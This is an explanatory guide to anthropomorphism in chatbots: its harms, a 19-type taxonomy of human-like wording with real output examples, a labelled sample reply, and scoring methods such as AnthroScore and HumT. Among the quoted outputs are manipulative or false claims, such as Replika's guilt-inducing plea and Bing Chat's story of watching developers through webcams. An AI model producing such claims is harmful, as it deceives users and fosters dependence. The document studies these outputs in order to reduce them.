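# Reducing harmful human-likeness in deployed language systems: design choices and output review

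## What makes a language system seem like a person, and why that can do harm

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. People attribute moods to the weather and intentions to cars, and they anthropomorphize software that produces language especially easily. When a chatbot outputs an apology, an opinion on the death penalty or a remark about its child, readers tend to picture somebody who is sorry, holds the opinion or has the child. Often this has no effect, or makes the software a little easier to use. But some users have put a program's supposed needs ahead of their own, and others have told a program things they would normally tell only a close friend. The companies that build and sell these systems control much of the wording that invites such responses, so they can change it.

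The most common psychological account comes from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), who argued that people fall back on their knowledge of other people when they want to explain something unfamiliar or want company. Loneliness strengthens this tendency. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as largely involuntary and cites experiments from the 1990s in which participants were polite to computers while knowing they were machines.

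### Wording, impression and harm

People use "anthropomorphic" to describe a sentence a system produces, how a reader interprets it, and the harm that may follow. Anyone who wants to reduce the harm has to distinguish between the three.

A human-like expression is wording in a system's output that can lead readers to attribute human qualities to the system. Because it is in the text, two people with the same written list can count it. Anthropomorphism is the reader's attribution of those qualities to the system. Perceived human-likeness is how human a system seems to its users, and researchers measure it with questionnaires or through the words users choose to describe the system. Harm is something bad that happens to the user, or to someone else, because of what the user came to believe or feel.

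Human-like wording, the impression that a system is like a person, and harm can each occur without the others. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, collected 395 outputs from systems that journalists, researchers or social media users had described as human-like or harmful, and sorted the wording into 19 types. In one case a chatbot produced "let's grab brunch", and the user asked how that was supposed to work with an AI. The wording implied a body, but the user did not believe the system had one. A strong impression can also grow out of very little text, as the history of ELIZA shows below. So a company that halves the number of human-like expressions in its output still needs separate evidence that users see the system differently or come to less harm.

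Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction from the designer's side. They reserve "anthropomimesis" for the deliberate introduction of human-like cues and use "anthropomorphism" for the interpretation. Much human-like wording, though, is an unintended result of how developers make these systems.

### How an assistant is made

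Modern assistants are built on language models, which developers train to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. People wrote most of that text, including accounts of their childhoods, headaches and favourite films, so a model that has learned to continue it can write in the first person too. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis by Gros, Li and Yu, which found that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training sources contain something that would be anthropomorphic coming from an AI, such as a claim to have cried at a movie.

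Before post-training, a model is a poor assistant, since it may answer a question with more questions. Developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant with a typical manner. Part of the training material is preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, marked to show which one people preferred. If people tend to prefer the warmer answer, the model becomes warmer, whether or not the developers intended it. Akbulut and colleagues say more generally that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may add human-like cues as a by-product. Post-training can also reduce such cues, and most general-purpose systems receive training that teaches them to deny being sentient.

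The company that deploys the model then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The company can use this prompt to give the system a persona (a name, character and manner), so the same model can serve as a bank's help desk or as a flirtatious companion.

Interface features such as a chat window, a human name, a realistic voice or an icon that suggests somebody is typing may also change how a user interprets the output, even when the wording stays the same.

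A design choice is anything the developer or deployer sets that can change the output or how people read it, from the training data to the product's name. A firm that rents a model from a large developer can usually rewrite the system prompt and redesign the interface, but it has little say over the training. Designers of older voice assistants wrote the jokes and playful remarks by hand and could remove them directly. In a language model, the same remark may come from the training text, post-training, the system prompt or some mixture of these, and a fix applied to the wrong source will probably not last.

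### From ELIZA to LaMDA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, usually called the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966 (IEEE Spectrum). ELIZA had no model of the world. It searched the typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up with a template attached to that keyword and put the pieces into a stock frame (Weizenbaum, 1966). A template for "I am" followed by anything could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.

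The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum saw that the patient, or the user, supplies the knowledge and insight in such an exchange, and he called these "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

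*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues from Weizenbaum's papers that he built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, not as a companion or a chatbot. This interest was already visible in a 1962 article, where he described how a simple board-game program kept up a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". People's reactions to ELIZA still surprised him. James Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* retells how Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew how the program worked, asked him to leave the room so that she could converse with it in private. Computer scientists now use the term "ELIZA effect" for cases where users read more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

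The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman turned the worry into a design principle in *IEEE Software* in January 1993. He objected to calling computers "intelligent" and argued that users want predictable tools that they control. He feared that people will blame a machine that seems intelligent for human failures, and that getting used to treating machines like people may lead them to treat each other like machines. The 1993 article is about the label and the metaphor, though people often remember it as an objection to computers that say "I". He applied the argument to the pronoun thirty years later, after reading a ChatGPT refusal that began with "My apologies". According to Kashmir Hill's reporting for the *New York Times*, which FlowingData quotes, he proposed a version stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. The rewording removes the apology and the "I", and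 it names the company that made the decision.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's conversational model LaMDA was a person and should be treated as one. The published conversations include sentences such as "I think I am human at my core." Lemoine's technical knowledge did not protect him from this impression, and a scientific career does not protect people either. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published essays about his talks with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He had renamed it Claudia, and Gleick quotes him as keeping his doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. Freire and colleagues hold that there is currently no independent empirical evidence of consciousness in such systems. Generated text that claims consciousness is weak evidence of it, since the training text is full of people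 describing their inner lives.

Whether chatbots should call themselves "I" is still disputed. In October 2026 *WIRED* interviewed Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's attachments to machines, in a piece that MIT News lists as *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'*. She described chatbots with human-like features becoming "dangerously enmeshed" with people.

### The harms, and how well anyone has documented them

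Writers on the subject have tested few of the many harms they list. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) found 22 works on the ethics of human-like chatbots that met their criteria, only six of which reported empirical studies. Akbulut and colleagues identify trust and emotional attachment as the two mechanisms most likely to do harm in the near term, and they call the longer-term social harms they describe hypothetical. The harms below are ordered roughly from the better documented to those supported mainly by argument.

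Some users become emotionally dependent on chatbots. A system that produces sympathy on demand, and sometimes expressions of need, can come to feel like a partner in a relationship with duties on both sides. Laestadius and colleagues, whose study Freire and colleagues summarise, analysed 582 mental-health-related posts from a Reddit community for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users treated the chatbot as having emotions and needs that they were obliged to look after, occasionally before their own. One Replika output in the collection by DeVrio and colleagues reads "You can't ignore me forever!", which might make a user feel guilty. Because the posts came from people who chose to write them, they show that this dependence exists but not how common it is. Companies have a motive not to examine the problem closely. "Dependence is problematic," the human-computer interaction researcher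 Lionel Robert told the *New York Times*, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Robert*, adding that it is also good for business.

Users also give away private facts. They do so out of a trust that comes from feeling close to the system and has little to do with whether the system, or the company, deserves it. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which users reported feeling compelled to reveal what they would ordinarily keep for a friend, partner or relative. Sympathetic replies tend to draw out more. In an early case, Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy, which made sense if the other party was a discreet listener. But text typed into a commercial chatbot goes to the company that runs it, and the user may be unable to get it back. Such confiding is documented, but the leaks, blackmail and harassment that might follow are still mostly predictions.

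A user can be deceived into believing a human is present, or can know the system is software and still believe a false claim about what it has done or felt. Meta AI, the assistant built into Meta's products, produced a sentence claiming that it had a child in a New York City school programme. This is obviously false, but it is less clear how many readers believe such claims, and the brunch example suggests that the crudest ones may be the least dangerous. DeVrio and colleagues suspect that claims better suited to a computer are easier to believe, such as Bing Chat's story of watching developers through their webcams.

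There is good evidence that people rely too heavily on AI answers, but only weak evidence that human-likeness is the cause. The proposed mechanism is that people take fluent, confident, personable wording as a sign of competence. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning problems. When the experimenters made its advice wrong, participants did worse than those who had no assistant, yet consulting it still raised their confidence. However, Shaw and Nave did not vary how human the assistant seemed. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming studied the human qualities people attribute to ChatGPT. People who credited it with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. Freire and colleagues, who review both studies, caution that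 the second shows an association, not causation. If the pattern holds, deleting "I feel" from a medical chatbot's output will do little to reduce overreliance, and designers should focus on its air of expertise instead.

The claim that human-like language misplaces responsibility is plausible but rests largely on argument. When a sentence makes the system the actor, it leaves out the people who built, configured and sold it. Brookings argues that responsibility looks vaguer if a system "decided" than if a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Shneiderman was already collecting newspaper headlines of this sort in 1993, including "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry". EPIC, a privacy organisation, has a current set that includes "ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family". Journalists wrote those headlines, so changing a chatbot's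 output would address only the part of the problem that comes from the system's own refusals, apologies and promises.

The devaluing of human expression is the hardest of these harms to test. DeVrio and colleagues mention it, along with a loss of social connection, among the long-term effects that scholars have proposed. The reasoning seems to be that "I'm sorry" means something because the person saying it has noticed and cares enough to say so. In the ELIZA transcript that Weizenbaum published in 1966, a rule produced the line "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED" from the user's own words. Current systems can produce such sentences for millions of people at almost no cost. Readers may come to discount sympathy in general, or only sympathy from machines, but nobody has shown which.

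### Why the aim is not to remove all of it

A system that produces language cannot avoid sounding somewhat human, because people made the language. In discussing their own taxonomy, DeVrio and colleagues stress that all writing has some style, and that a reader can take any style as a sign that somebody chose it. Seekins, in *'Mirages of humanity'*, a summary of earlier work by Abercrombie and colleagues, adds that users may personify a system even when its designers have tried to leave out human-like cues. A team that decides which ways of talking are truly human can also imply that people who talk otherwise are less than human.

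Some human-like wording also helps. Freire and colleagues accept that it can make systems more usable and comfortable, and propose that designers avoid cues whose social implications exceed what the system needs to do its job. Ferrario and colleagues found authors who argue that human-like cues in mental health services bring relief and make people more open to care. A contributor to the exchange *On AI Anthropomorphism* suggested that the interface may be an "I" because that style of interaction seems to work for humans, although the model underneath is probably a "we", since it contains the writing of hundreds of thousands of people.

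Removing human-like behavior from a language system can also do harm. *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes between a search engine and a companion. Bing Chat's professed desires had no use in search, and Microsoft could have trained them out before release. But Replika's users had already formed attachments when the company abruptly switched off erotic role-play after a legal order, and many were devastated. A deployer therefore has to judge each expression in the context of the product and consider the people already using it.

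A team first lists the human-like expressions that matter for its product, then measures how often they occur, either by hand or with a judge model, which is a language model that labels other models' outputs. It traces the frequent ones to the design choices behind them and considers what researchers know about their effects on users. The team then decides which features to keep, limit or remove, within the limits set by laws and company standards. Next, it makes an intervention, a deliberate change meant to make output less human-like or to reduce the harm it does. The most familiar kind is a disclosure, a statement to the user that the system is an AI or is not a person. Finally, the team checks the result with an output review, in which it samples generated text, then labels and scores it against the written list. It repeats the review whenever the underlying model changes.

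## Identifying the wording that reads as human

The taxonomy by DeVrio and colleagues is probably the best available checklist for reviewing a product's output. Its 19 types cover declarations of love and claims to be alive, but also a "maybe", an exclamation mark and a polite refusal. The types overlap, and some fit almost any sentence, so it helps to know how the list was made before relying on it.

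### How the researchers built the list

The taxonomy is based on 395 system replies, each paired with one user message, from 50 published sources. The team included exchanges that somebody had called harmful, even if nobody had called the system human-like, because people can anthropomorphize without noticing. At least two of the five researchers read each reply and marked anything a reader might take as human. They made 3,954 annotations, about ten per reply, and grouped them into types. The team worked through the sources ten at a time and stopped when new ones yielded no further types. They also compared the result with eight earlier publications on human-like language and design.

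A reviewer who uses the list and marks wording this generously will find something to label in nearly every reply. A label therefore means only that the wording could read as human, not that it is a fault.

The sample also leans towards scandals. Fifteen of the 50 sources concern Microsoft's Bing Chat and seven concern Replika, and nine in ten date from 2022 to 2024. The sample covers threats and pleading well, but readers cannot infer from it how often a help desk's assistant produces them. Every case is in English, and DeVrio and colleagues acknowledge that they read with standard American English as their norm.

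### Five lenses for a first reading

Before the 19 types come five "lenses", which are broad angles from which to read a reply.

- **Internal states:** the wording suggests experience or perception, as in "I find myself pondering questions". Even "Thank you for understanding" qualifies, since it implies that there is something inside to understand.
- **Social positioning:** the wording places the system in a relationship or a community ("Thank you, friend").
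- **Materiality:** the wording suggests a body, or an experience that somebody had at a particular time and place. Google's Bard produced a remark that an incense was "really a pleasure to experience".
- **Autonomy:** the wording suggests decisions, intentions or moral judgments, including a choice to follow rules.
- **Communication skills:** the wording shows skill in handling the conversation itself, for example by asking questions or adopting a casual tone.

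Several of these apply to all text if taken literally. DeVrio and colleagues concede that communication always involves intent and that most language is social to some extent. So a reviewer has to look for wording that makes the system seem more human than the answer requires.

A reviewer can check a new batch of output one lens at a time, or start with a worrying phrase, identify which lens it belongs under, and search for others like it. For example, if a user complains that a chatbot mentioned its lunch, the reviewer can use the materiality lens to search for claims about commuting, sleeping and having a family.

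### The 19 types

All the examples below are real outputs. XiaoIce, Pi and Kindroid are companion chatbots. A phrase can belong to several types, and a type can belong to several lenses. The last column gives only the closest lens. DeVrio and colleagues give eleven of these pairings as illustrations, and the other eight follow from their descriptions of the types.

| Type of expression | The wording suggests that the system can or does… | Example | Closest lens |
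|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | think, reason, remember or understand | "I understand your interest" (Claude 2) | Internal states |
| Self-assessment | judge its own abilities, knowledge and actions | "My previous response was an error on my part" (Meta AI) | Autonomy |
| Self-awareness and identity | have a concept of itself | "Hello, this is Bing." (Bing Chat) | Social positioning |
| Self-comparison | see itself in relation to others | "nobody is exactly like me" (LaMDA) | Social positioning |
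| Personality | have character traits | "I'm being honest and gossipy" (Bing Chat) | Internal states |
| Perspectives | hold opinions, preferences or values | "I don't think Microsoft has made a mess of Bing" (Bing Chat) | Internal states |
| Relationships | form social bonds, or want to | "You are one of my favorite users" (Bing Chat) | Social positioning |
| Reciprocation | return the user's style, actions or feelings | "What a coincidence! Someone also refused me today" (XiaoIce) | Social positioning |
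| Pretense and authenticity | match or mismatch its inside and its outside | "I am a leading expert in time and clocks" (Bing Chat) | Internal states |
| Emotions | feel | "Love that show!" (Kindroid) | Internal states |
| Intention | have aims and act on them | "I try to be respectful and polite" (Bing Chat) | Autonomy |
| Morality | tell right from wrong and answer for its acts | "I have a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat" (Bing Chat) | Autonomy |
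| Conventionality | recognise and follow social norms | "You have to respect the authority of GMT" (Bing Chat) | Autonomy |
| (Dis)agreeableness | comply warmly, or oppose the user | "nice to meet you!" (Pi); "Why are you so stubborn?" (Bing Chat) | Communication skills |
| Vulnerability | suffer hurt, fear or worry, or set boundaries | "Don't use or manipulate me" (LaMDA) | Internal states |
| Right to privacy | have secrets and a right to keep them | "They are asking me to reveal information about myself" (Bing Chat) | Autonomy |
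| Anticipation, recall and change | know past and future and the passing of time | "I will remember this conversation in a few months" (Claude 3) | Materiality |
| Embodiment | have a body, human or otherwise | "I sit quietly for a while every day" (LaMDA) | Materiality |
| Deliberate language manipulation | choose how it expresses itself | "Whatcha up to?" (Kindroid) | Communication skills |

Three types are easy to confuse. Self-awareness and identity covers wording that answers the question "What am I?", self-comparison covers "What am I in relation to others?", and personality covers "What am I like in the world?" Morality and conventionality are also easy to confuse. A refusal belongs under morality if the reason given is that something is wrong, and under conventionality if the reason is that it is against the rules.

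Earlier research paid little attention to wording in which a system expresses vulnerability or claims a right to privacy. Both deserve careful review in any product used for long conversations, because they suggest that the user owes the system something. Some Replika users, for example, felt obliged to look after their chatbot's needs.

Deliberate language manipulation is the most loosely defined type. It includes "Haha", "Hmm", missing capital letters, rhetorical questions and even answering a question. A reviewer who applies the full definition will label everything, so a team should probably limit it to the few stylistic habits the team could change.

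### Denials, hedges and apologies

Some of the wording that designers add to make a system seem less human is also on the list. DeVrio and colleagues classify a sentence from Google's Gemini, "I'm just a language model!", as self-comparison. Although it denies being human, it compares the speaker with something else and implies that the speaker knows what it is. Similarly, they argue that while a claim to eat suggests a body, a statement that the system cannot eat suggests a mind that recognises its own limits. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) also counts the stock phrase "As an AI language model" as human-like, and reports that such disclaimers appeared in the same conversations as plenty of other human-like wording.

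A clumsy denial of being human can leave the original problem in place. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), people rewrote outputs to sound less human. One participant changed a claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI", which discloses that the system is an AI but still implies that it had a youth.

None of this shows that denials do harm. DeVrio and colleagues infer the hint of self-awareness from the wording and did not test it on readers. Somebody who learns from "I'm just a language model!" that no person is there has learned something true and useful, which seems to matter more than the hint. The practical answer is to label denials separately from claims, so that a system's count of human-like expressions doesn't rise every time it correctly states what it is. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in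 *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, already do something like this in AnthroBench, their automated test of 14 behaviours. For traits such as sentience or a body, AnthroBench counts a reply only if it claims or implies that the system has the trait.

Hedging is harder to deal with. Phrases such as "maybe", "not necessarily" and "might not" help prevent overreliance by signalling that an answer may be wrong. They also suggest a speaker who has weighed up what it knows, so they belong under self-assessment. Replacing them with a number does not reliably fix this. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, some participants saw signs of a mind in "maybe", and some saw them in "Confidence: 100%".

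Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, proposes attributing uncertainty to the evidence rather than the speaker. Under this rule, a coding assistant outputs "Unverified." instead of "It seems like it might be." That is too terse for most customers, but the same idea can be applied in fuller sentences. "The refund date is not confirmed yet" is as good a warning as "I'm not sure when you'll get your refund", and it is clearer about what is uncertain. When labelling a hedge, a reviewer should therefore note whether the sentence presents the system or the fact as uncertain.

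A word search cannot distinguish wording that reads as human from ordinary technical usage, so a person or a good judge model has to read the sentence. Miller counted hedges with fixed text patterns, and the matches that remained after the rules took effect included "could be shorter", which described a piece of code and expressed no doubt. Similarly, "the documentation recommends" looks like a preference and "basically a wrapper" looks like chat, but both are ordinary technical usage.

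Apologies fall under more types than almost any other wording. If the reader takes an apology as sincere, it expresses an emotion. It can also accept responsibility (morality), follow a social script (conventionality) or soften a refusal (agreeableness), as in GPT-4's "I'm sorry, but I really can't do that". Bing Chat produced a hostile apology, "I'm sorry, but I don't think you are sorry". Cheng and colleagues describe "I'm sorry" as conveying emotion, empathy and a sense of self.

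It helps to check first whether an apology offers sympathy or admits a mistake. "I'm sorry to hear that you're feeling sad" offers sympathy, and mainly expresses a feeling that the system is not known to have. The user learns from "Apologies for the mistake!" that an earlier answer was wrong. Deleting that apology would lose this information, though the wording could be plainer.

### One reply, labelled

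Suppose a customer tells a utility company's assistant that she moved last week, her bill still shows her old address, and the move has been stressful. The assistant replies: "Oh no, I'm so sorry! Moving house stressed me out too. I think we can fix this together. How are you feeling?"

The reviewer needs the customer's message as well as the reply, because "too" signals a shared feeling only if the customer mentioned one. The table leaves out first-person pronouns because they appear in so many replies that a separate count is more useful. Including them would add self-awareness and identity to the entries for three of the five phrases.

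| Phrase | Types | Lenses | Where two reviewers could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no," | Emotions; deliberate language manipulation | Internal states; communication skills | Is it dismay, or a filler that readers skip? |
| "I'm so sorry!" | Emotions; agreeableness | Internal states; communication skills | Is it sympathy for the stress, routine courtesy (conventionality) or an admission of blame for the bill (morality)? |
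| "Moving house stressed me out too." | Embodiment; emotions; reciprocation; anticipation, recall and change | Materiality; internal states; social positioning | Does past stress also count as vulnerability? |
| "I think we can fix this together." | Intelligence; relationships | Internal states; social positioning | Is "I think" a thought or a hedge (self-assessment)? Does "we" mean the customer and the system, or does it include the company's staff? |
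| "How are you feeling?" | Relationships; deliberate language manipulation | Social positioning; communication skills | Is it a polite formula, or a show of empathy (emotions)? |

The sentence about moving house is the easiest to judge. No language model has ever moved house, so the claim is false on any reading, and the only open question is how many labels to give it. "I'm so sorry!" is much harder because the right label depends on what the reader thinks the apology is for, which is unclear from the text.

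Human raters show the same pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues had 37 people label 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. The raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a reply claimed a personal history, but only 56% of the time on whether it showed empathy. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.62 for personal history, the highest of the 13 behaviours labelled, and 0.11 for empathy. A team can therefore expect its reviewers to disagree about the apology and the closing question even after training. A written rule such as "label an apology as morality only if it names an error" helps. Where reviewers still disagree, the team learns more by recording both labels than by forcing a single answer.

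The "we" needs its own rule. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues noticed the pronoun in "When we view a dialogue" and thought it placed the system among humans. In a company's assistant, "we" may mean the company, as in "we will send a new bill". Here, "together" makes that reading less likely because it presents a billing correction as a joint project.

The table assigns twelve labels to only five phrases, so the labels do not necessarily represent twelve separate problems. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used judge models to label about 1.1 million replies, including for whether a reply sounded emotional and whether it sounded like a member of the user's own community. They warn that a single phrase, such as "I understand how frustrating that is", can count as evidence for both. The number of phrases better indicates how much text needs attention,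 while the labels show what kind of impression the text may create.

Every phrase in the reply has a label. The reply also contains no information about the bill or about when the company will correct the customer's address.

### What the labels leave open

The taxonomy does not rank its types by strength. "Whatcha up to?" and "Don't use or manipulate me" each illustrate one type, although most people would find the second more disturbing. DeVrio and colleagues leave to later research whether claims about morality, for example, create a stronger impression than claims about a body. They also leave open how types combine. An admission of limits might offset a show of intelligence, or it might make the speaker seem even more human.

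The taxonomy also does not link any type to a harm. The researchers chose some cases because someone had called the exchange harmful, but they did not study which words caused the harm. A lower count can also leave the one plainly false claim in place. The utility company could cut the labels in the table from twelve to six by removing "Oh no", the apology and the closing question, and still tell its customers that the assistant once moved house.

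The method leaves other gaps in the list. Each case covers a single exchange, so the list helps little with impressions that build up over weeks. It also covers only text, not the voice, the name or the typing icon. Some readers in the study by Cheng and colleagues found grammatical and factual errors human-like because they expected a machine to be correct, but none of the 19 types covers such errors.

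### Later schemes

Most schemes from 2025 and 2026 are narrower and suit more specific jobs. Karami and colleagues worked from more ordinary material. They read 2,000 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and added the responses to 100 prompts designed to provoke human-like output. Their 17 behaviours include "relationship and service framing", which covers offers such as "I'll be glad to help". A utility company will see such offers far more often than expressions of existential dread. Some of their labels are unconvincing. For example, they count "I see", in a reply about a blocked website, as a sign of embodiment because it refers to vision, but most English speakers would take it to mean "I understand". Like DeVrio and colleagues, they did not measure how users react.

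Pawar and colleagues cut their list to nine cues that a judge model can label at scale. They dropped embodiment because nobody can verify it from text alone and because earlier work had found it to be rare. The first reason is weak if the aim is to review wording, since a reviewer can see that "Moving house stressed me out too" claims a human experience without checking whether the claim is true. Their scheme would still label that sentence as personal history, emotion and relatability. Two human checkers accepted 94% and 95% of the judge's empathy labels, compared with 56% agreement in AnthroBench, but they only had to say whether a label they were shown was right, and most of the replies contained no empathy cue.

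Miller's scheme is narrower still. Its seven rules for software tools prohibit the first person, displays of feeling, hedging, stated preferences, references to earlier conversation, chatty framing and social pleasantries. Miller compares the rules with the 19 types and concedes that they miss metaphor, intention, self-awareness and humour. They also don't cover claims to have a body. The rules would flag the sentence about moving house in the utility company's reply for its "me" and perhaps for its feeling, but a reworded version could pass with the invented event still in it.

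*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) treats human-likeness as something designers can tune, not only as a risk. It sorts cues into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones, so it covers avatars and actions as well as wording, and it places each cue on a scale from low to high. "I", "maybe" and "please" are low-level linguistic cues, while justifying an action or steering a conversation is a high-level one. This scale comes closest to the ranking that the 19 types lack, but it mainly reflects how complex a cue is and how closely it approaches human behaviour, not how harmful it is. For example, "me" counts as a low-level cue even in a sentence where the system claims personal experiences it never had.

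The 19 types still seem better for a first reading of a new product's output, because reviewers tend to miss what their list leaves out. Once a team knows which types its own system produces, it can drop the rest and define the remaining few more precisely.

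## Measuring human-likeness in outputs

Once a team has a list of expressions, it can count how often its system produces them, most simply with a word search. Two published scores, AnthroScore and HumT, use a language model's probabilities instead of a word list, and a team can also use judge models to label each reply. None of these methods measures how human the system seems to users, so a team has to ask users to find out. AnthroBench is the most complete test available, and it has been checked against the impressions of real users.

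### Word searches

Miller wrote 82 text patterns to find the expressions that the seven rules for software tools prohibit, and ran them over replies from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to 30 programming tasks. With no system prompt, 390 conversations produced 1,233 matches, or about three each. Of these, 735 were first-person pronouns, three were stated preferences and four were references to earlier conversation. Because pronouns make up most of such a total, a team should report each group of patterns separately.

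False matches are common. Miller left "hello" out of the patterns because 92% of its 148 occurrences were inside code, such as lines that print the word on the screen. "Earlier" and "previously" were also unreliable, since they can describe the order of events in a program. When a system prompt prohibited references to earlier conversation, matches for such references rose from four to six, perhaps because the stricter style encouraged precise statements about time.

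Pronoun counts have fewer false matches, but a higher count does not necessarily mean a worse reply. The utility company's reply to the customer who had moved house contains four first-person pronouns, and so does this one: "I've found your bill. It has your old address, so I've asked billing to correct it. I'll email you when they send us the new one." A word search cannot distinguish the two replies, even though only the first contains an invented past.

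Longer replies also have more room for matches, so a team that compares two versions of a system should report matches per thousand words as well as the share of replies with at least one match. Word searches are still the best tool for wording with a fixed form, such as pronouns, greetings and stock offers of help. They cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result on the same text.

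### AnthroScore

AnthroScore measures how human a writer makes something sound when describing it. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (*AnthroScore*, 2024) developed it to study how researchers and journalists write about technology. It uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words.

Take the sentence "The language model understands how to translate." The program replaces "The language model" with a blank, and the masked model (RoBERTa) estimates how likely each word is to fill it. The program then adds up the probabilities of human pronouns such as "he" and "she", does the same for non-human pronouns such as "it", and compares the two:

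AnthroScore of a sentence = log [ P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns) ]

A longer text's score is the average score of the sentences that mention the thing in question. The score uses the natural logarithm, so 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and 1 means the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. Most technical writing scores far below zero. In a random sample of sentences about algorithms, models and similar things, the average was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

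To validate AnthroScore, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. After two rounds, they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87). Sentences they labelled anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. This supports using AnthroScore to compare large bodies of text, but does not show that any particular score separates human-like sentences from the rest.

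The published examples show why single scores need careful interpretation. In one high-scoring sentence, large language models "don't actually think" and make things up. The sentence denies them a human quality, but its verbs usually have people as their subjects. A low-scoring sentence credits AI models with the capability to mimic human cognition, but the models are the object of "making", so a human pronoun would sound odd in the blank.

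*AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) tested AnthroScore on 600 hand-labelled sentences from AI research. AnthroScore rarely gave a high score, so it produced almost no false alarms but missed most of the human-like sentences. It missed some because it blanks out the whole noun phrase. In "conscious AI systems", for example, it removes "conscious", the word that makes the phrase human-like. It found only 11% of the phrases that give an AI a human role, such as "the AI coach", and 2% of those that give it a human possession, such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". The test was somewhat harsh, because a sentence counted as found only if it scored above 1, a cutoff that suits a yes/no detector better than a sliding scale. But an older program that lets the masked model fill the blank with any word, not just a pronoun, did better on the same sentences.

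The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of instrument. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) uses a yes/no version of AnthroScore that counts a whole text as anthropomorphic if any sentence scores above zero. On this measure, 48% of research abstracts about large language models contained anthropomorphism in December 2024, up from just over 40% in January 2023. In a separate project cited by Lonke and colleagues, human annotators labelled 3.7% of sentences from abstracts and news articles as explicitly anthropomorphic and another 19.3% as ambiguous. Both results can be right, because an abstract has several sentences and needs only one match to count.

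AnthroScore's main drawback for output review is that it needs text *about* the system, and a chatbot's replies are mostly about bills, recipes or code. Miller adapted it by blanking out the first "I" in a sentence, or by adding "The" and a blank to the start of sentences without a first-person pronoun. This addition lowers the score whatever the sentence is about, because "it" has many uses that "he" and "she" lack. Replies in a restricted, impersonal style needed the addition in 99% of sentences, compared with 77% for ordinary replies, so some of the measured difference between them came from the method. AnthroScore is better suited to customer reviews, support tickets and the company's own marketing, where people describe the product.

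### HumT

HumT, short for human-like tone, does work on a system's own replies. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, start from the idea that some sentences sound like something a particular person would say, while others could come from a manual or a sign. They place a short phrase before the text and have GPT-2, a language model from 2019, calculate how probable the whole string is:

HumT = log [ ( P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text) ) / P("It said" + text) ]

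The program uses only the first 300 characters of the text, repeats the calculation 100 times and averages the probabilities. A score above zero means the text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said".

Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" a probability of three in a billion, "She said Hello!" two in a billion and "It said Hello!" one in a billion. The ratio of the first two combined to the third is 5, and its natural logarithm, the score, is about 1.6. This is above zero, so "Hello!" has a human-like tone. The paper reports that the real score for "Hello!" is also positive, as are those for "I'd like to eat healthy" and "You can call me Claude", while a string of computer code scores below zero.

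Real averages are much closer to zero. In PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries chose between chatbot answers, one group of answers averaged 0.08 and the other 0.04. These averages correspond to ratios of about 1.08 and 1.04, a difference of roughly 4%. The paper's main finding is that preferred answers were less human-like, so the lower average must be theirs. However, the sentence that gives the two figures lists them the other way round. A gap this small can be reliable across thousands of answers, but it is not useful for judging a single answer.

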